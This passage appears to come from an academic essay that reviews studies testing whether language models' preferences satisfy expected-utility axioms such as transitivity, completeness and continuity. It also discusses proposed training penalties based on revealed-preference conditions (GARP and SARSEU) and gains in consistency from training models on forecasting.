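Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that larger models have more coherent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers put each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility scale with random errors to the answers. On this scale, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

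P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its errors, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

This scale predicted answers better for larger models. Larger models were also more decisive, and the largest had cycles in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. Independence and continuity together imply that the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, and larger models came closer to this.

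Larger models followed the standard theory less closely in how they discounted delayed rewards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount in 1 to 60 months. As models got larger, hyperbolic discounting fitted their choices better and constant discounting fitted them worse. This doesn't show that the models are dynamically inconsistent, because the experiment didn't let them reconsider a plan when the date arrived.

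Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put the claim about scale to a harder test. They took statements from the same list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best in one respect. They checked the ladders, kept 100, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. So the model should never become less likely to choose a version over a given other statement as the versions improve.

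Averaged over 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. The table gives the pass rates for models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
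| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since GPT-5.4-Mini outperformed GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

These pass rates look much worse than a cycle rate below 1 per cent partly because the ladder test is easier to fail. Suppose a model prefers all seven steps of a ladder to some other statement but makes a random mistake in 5 per cent of comparisons. It would pass only about 74 per cent of the time, because almost any mistake above the bottom step makes the sequence fall. The same error rate would produce cycles in under 5 per cent of triples. The ladders also vary in small steps, whereas triples drawn from 500 assorted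 outcomes often contain options that are easy to rank.

The measure can also be too easy to pass. A model that rejects all seven steps passes, because its rate of choosing the ladder never falls. Opus 4.6 has the best score in the table, but its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladders to the top. It may have passed often because the other statement was clearly better or clearly worse than every step.

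GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, had the lowest score, 10.1 per cent. The hybrid model scored 79.5 per cent, but its later training may not explain the difference, because the researchers measured the base model differently. They read its probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, which can reveal tiny dips that 20 answers would miss.

### Rankings that depend on the order of the options

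Both of these studies averaged a model's answers over the two orders of presentation. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the orders separate. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity. Each combination of severity level and order gave one set of choices, so there were 12 sets for each model and 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

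In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the more likely answer for every pair. Random choices among seven principles would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets, so the models' answers had structure. But the model followed the ranking decisively in only 8 sets, choosing the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair, and 6 of those sets came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, in which the model would draw a new ranking for each answer.

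Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok's ranking almost reversed. A tendency to pick the first option could produce this even if the principles had no effect on the model's choices. If the first story in each pair always comes from higher up some fixed list, a model that always picks the first story will appear to rank the principles in the order of the list, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking.

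Averaging over all 12 sets made the models look much more coherent. Four of the five then each fitted a single ranking, and these four rankings were similar. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

Averaging a model's choices over the two orders can be useful. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time when x comes first and 20 per cent when it comes second. The average of 55 per cent may reveal a weak preference for x despite a strong habit of choosing the first option. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility scales predicted new answers better when they averaged over the two orders. But if the model trades as it answers, an exploiter can list first whichever item it wants the model to take, and the model's average preferences will offer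 little protection.

Models come closer to satisfying the axioms when they can compare options by a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. The models did worst when the researchers moved an option to another position or added a third, clearly worse investment. These changes mostly changed how strongly a model favoured an option, so they affected its choice only when two options were close.

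### What a forced choice leaves out

All these tests make different assumptions about completeness. Tak and colleagues count a model's preferences as complete if its answer stays the same when the order of the options is reversed. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" to mean the probability that the model answers with a label from the menu.

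Mazeika and colleagues also interpret order effects differently from Tak and colleagues. If a model answers A whichever option comes first, they count this as indifference, because its answers average out to 50–50. The table shows how the three approaches would treat some simple cases:

| The model's attitude and answers | Tak and colleagues | Mazeika and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
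| Exactly indifferent, always answers A | Incomplete | Undecided | Complete |
| Has a preferential gap, always answers A | Incomplete | Undecided | Complete |
| Has a preferential gap, always picks the same option | Complete | Decisive | Complete |

Only the first model has complete preferences as expected utility theory defines them. The two models look the same in every column, because both have to pick something and they give identical answers.

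Adding "Indifferent" as a permitted answer doesn't solve the problem. When asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3 reasoned that the answer depended on an interest rate the question didn't give, and answered "Indifferent". That seems more like an inability to compare the options than a judgement that they are equally good.

Raising the later amount slightly would help to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If Qwen3 were exactly indifferent between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it should choose $106 tomorrow over $100 today. If it still answered Indifferent, while preferring $106 tomorrow to $105 tomorrow, it would be acting like an agent with a preferential gap.

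Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger change. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. It took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so it doesn't always answer A out of habit. But an agent that couldn't rank $3,000 against the car could still prefer $10,000 to the car, so an offer of $3,010 would have been more informative.

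The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues come close to a small-improvement test. Their idea of improving one option comes from Caspar Hare, whose puzzle about opaque sweetening concerns agents with gaps. When a model chooses A over B and then B over an improved A, Ajayi and colleagues conclude that its preferences are intransitive. But an agent with a gap between B and both versions of A could make the same choices by picking arbitrarily. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so even an arbitrary pick would look decisive when they repeated the question.

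Researchers could check for a gap using the formula from Mazeika and colleagues. On average, models preferred the higher of two steps on the same ladder about 97 per cent of the time. Suppose a model prefers step 5 to step 4 at that rate, and chooses step 4 over some other statement half the time. If errors are independent and all three statements have the same variance, the formula implies that the model should also choose step 5 over the other statement 97 per cent of the time. A rate near one half would point to a gap, but not conclusively, because steps 4 and 5 are worded alike and may share errors that cancel out when the model compares them. Researchers could therefore vary the size of the improvement, as Thornley and colleagues did with the coins in their test of a small language model.

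### Penalizing violations directly

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes penalizing a model for incoherent choices during training. The trainer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and impose a larger penalty the further those answers are from fitting a single utility function. Nobody would have to label the right answers. The penalty would select for coherence more directly than any of the earlier cases did.

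One of his penalties uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about shoppers. In each problem t, the model sees a list of prices p_t and spends its budget on a basket of goods x_t. If it could have afforded another basket x_s, meaning that

p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t,

then its choice reveals that it ranks x_t at least as high as x_s. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids a chain of such rankings from x_t to x_s if x_t cost less than the budget when the model chose x_s. Afriat's theorem states that the choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, for which more is always better, fits them all.

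Two choices are enough to violate it. Suppose a model has $10 to spend each week:

| | Price per kilo | Choice | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Apples $2, oranges $1 | 4 kg of apples, 2 kg of oranges | $8 |
| Week 2 | Apples $1, oranges $2 | 2 kg of apples, 4 kg of oranges | $8 |

Each week, the model could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left. So the model ranked the apple-heavy basket above the other in its first choice and below it in its second.

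To measure the violation, Andrews shrinks the budgets on paper until the contradiction disappears. With less than 80 per cent of the budget, the model could not afford the other basket in either week. The largest fraction that removes the contradiction is called the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. Here the CCEI is 0.8, so the penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.2. If the model instead bought 3.5 kilos of apples and 3 of oranges in the first week, and the reverse in the second, the other basket would cost $9.50 and the penalty would be 0.05. If it bought mostly whichever fruit was cheaper, say 6 kilos of it and 2 of the other, the penalty would be zero. Because the penalty can shrink in small steps, training could reduce the violation gradually.

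The index can miss a violation when another basket costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing prices at random makes such ties extremely unlikely. A measure of how much money an exploiter could extract would not miss these violations, but it can jump when the model's choices change slightly, which makes it less convenient for training.

This penalty may have little to correct in simple problems. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found average CCEI values above 0.997 when they gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. He expects the penalty to matter more with more goods and more varied prices. He also cites Wen's finding that telling models to act as particular kinds of experts substantially reduced their compliance with GARP.

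### Choices that depend on uncertain events

GARP doesn't involve probabilities, so a model can satisfy it and still handle risk incoherently. For risk, Andrews uses a condition by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito called the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. The model divides its budget among securities that each pay off in one possible event. Its choices satisfy SARSEU if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function fit them all. Under that utility function, extra money must never become more valuable as the agent gets richer.

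Suppose one security pays $1 per unit if it rains and another pays $1 per unit if it stays dry. On the first day, the rain security costs $2 and the dry one costs $1, and a model with $5 buys 2 units of rain and 1 of dry. On the second day, the prices are reversed, and the model spends $50 on 10 units of rain and 20 of dry. These choices satisfy GARP because the model couldn't have afforded the second basket on the first day.

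But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Buying more of the more expensive security makes sense only if its event is likely enough to justify the price. The first day's choice implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second day's choice implies the reverse.

SARSEU detects this by multiplying the ratio of the rain price to the dry price on the first day, when the model bought more rain, by the ratio of the dry price to the rain price on the second, when it bought more dry. For an expected utility maximizer, the product can't exceed 1, because the probabilities cancel out and only the declining value of extra money remains. Here it is 2 × 2 = 4. Andrews measures the violation by ignoring differences between payoffs until the condition holds. Here he would have to ignore payoffs that differ by a factor of two, which gives a penalty of 0.5. He knows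 of no study that has applied SARSEU to a language model's choices.

### Which axioms the penalties reach

GARP has the same form as Suzumura consistency, the condition that forbids a chain of weak rankings from ending in a strict preference the other way. The penalty therefore applies to more than cycles of strict preference. SARSEU adds the sure-thing principle, the analogue of independence for uncertain events. But it tests that principle together with fixed probabilities and a particular shape of utility function, so a failure doesn't show which of the three is violated.

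Both conditions presuppose completeness, because they assume that the model ranks each basket it buys at least as high as everything else it could afford. A model might instead have one utility function for apples and another for oranges, with a gap between two baskets whenever one has more apples and the other has more oranges. It could make the two purchases in the fruit example without acting against its preferences in either week, and it would still receive a penalty of 0.2.

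Such a model could avoid the penalty by forming a preference where it had none, or by always choosing the same way without one. Passing the test therefore shows only that some complete ranking fits the model's choices. If developers wanted to preserve a gap in the model's preferences, such as the lack of preference between run lengths that DReST training aims for, they would have to exempt the relevant choices from the penalty.

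No penalty of this kind can enforce continuity. Andrews notes that continuity conditions place no restriction on preferences over a finite collection of options. Suppose a model prefers a sure $20 to any gamble between $30 and $10, however small the chance of $10. In the continuity questions of Tak and colleagues, it would take the gamble only when the chance of $30 reached 100 per cent. It would pass because it would switch exactly once, even though it violates continuity.

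An expected utility maximizer could give the same answers if it assigned utilities of 1 to $30, 0 to $20 and −20 to $10. At a 95 per cent chance of $30, the gamble is worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so this agent also refuses until the chance reaches 100 per cent. If the chance rose in finer steps, a maximizer could still match the answers with a lower utility for $10, just as a large enough weight on death let one match the lexicographic agent with its candy bars.

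A model that switches back and forth as the chance of $30 rises fails Tak and colleagues' test, but it doesn't necessarily violate continuity. It prefers a smaller chance of the better prize to a larger one, which conflicts with independence.

### Coherence from accurate forecasts

Training can also improve coherence without a penalty for incoherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how close the probability was to the outcome, but not on whether the model's forecasts agreed with one another.

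The researchers then tested the model with checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Daniel Paleka and colleagues. The checks detect contradictions between related forecasts, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. A bettor who staked 50 cents against each forecast, at the odds the forecaster considers fair, would make 25 cents whether or not it rained. Chandak and colleagues report that training improved the scores based on such guaranteed profits by 44 per cent, and a second set of consistency scores by 19 per cent.

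Rewarding accuracy can have this effect because contradictory forecasts can't all be accurate. The true probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 100 per cent, but the two forecasts add up to 120, so their errors total at least 20 percentage points. The squared errors are smallest when the two errors are equal, and even then they add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A reward based on squared error, like the one Chandak and colleagues used, is therefore lower on average for a forecaster who contradicts itself than for one who reports the true probabilities. In Sober's terms, there was selection for accuracy and selection of coherence.

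Correcting contradictions directly had narrower effects. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a method that adjusts a model's forecasts so that one kind of check no longer finds a guaranteed profit from betting against them. The method made forecasts more consistent on that check, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy. It changed the model's answers without retraining it, so Andrews's penalties might have broader effects, although a model could still learn to be consistent about groceries while remaining inconsistent about everything else.

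The forecasting result concerns probabilities, not preferences. A model could give perfectly coherent forecasts and still have cyclic preferences. Training towards the true probabilities improves coherence because those probabilities are coherent, and events eventually show whether a forecast was accurate. This kind of training doesn't carry over to preferences, because no event shows whether a model was right to prefer an apple to an orange.

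A designer can instead supply a standard for preferences, and the result depends on whether that standard is coherent. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to choose investments according to a utility function with a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama to agree with the votes of simulated citizens, six for each question. Majority votes can form a cycle, as they did on Bales's company board. If these votes formed one, the training would have rewarded the model for violating transitivity.
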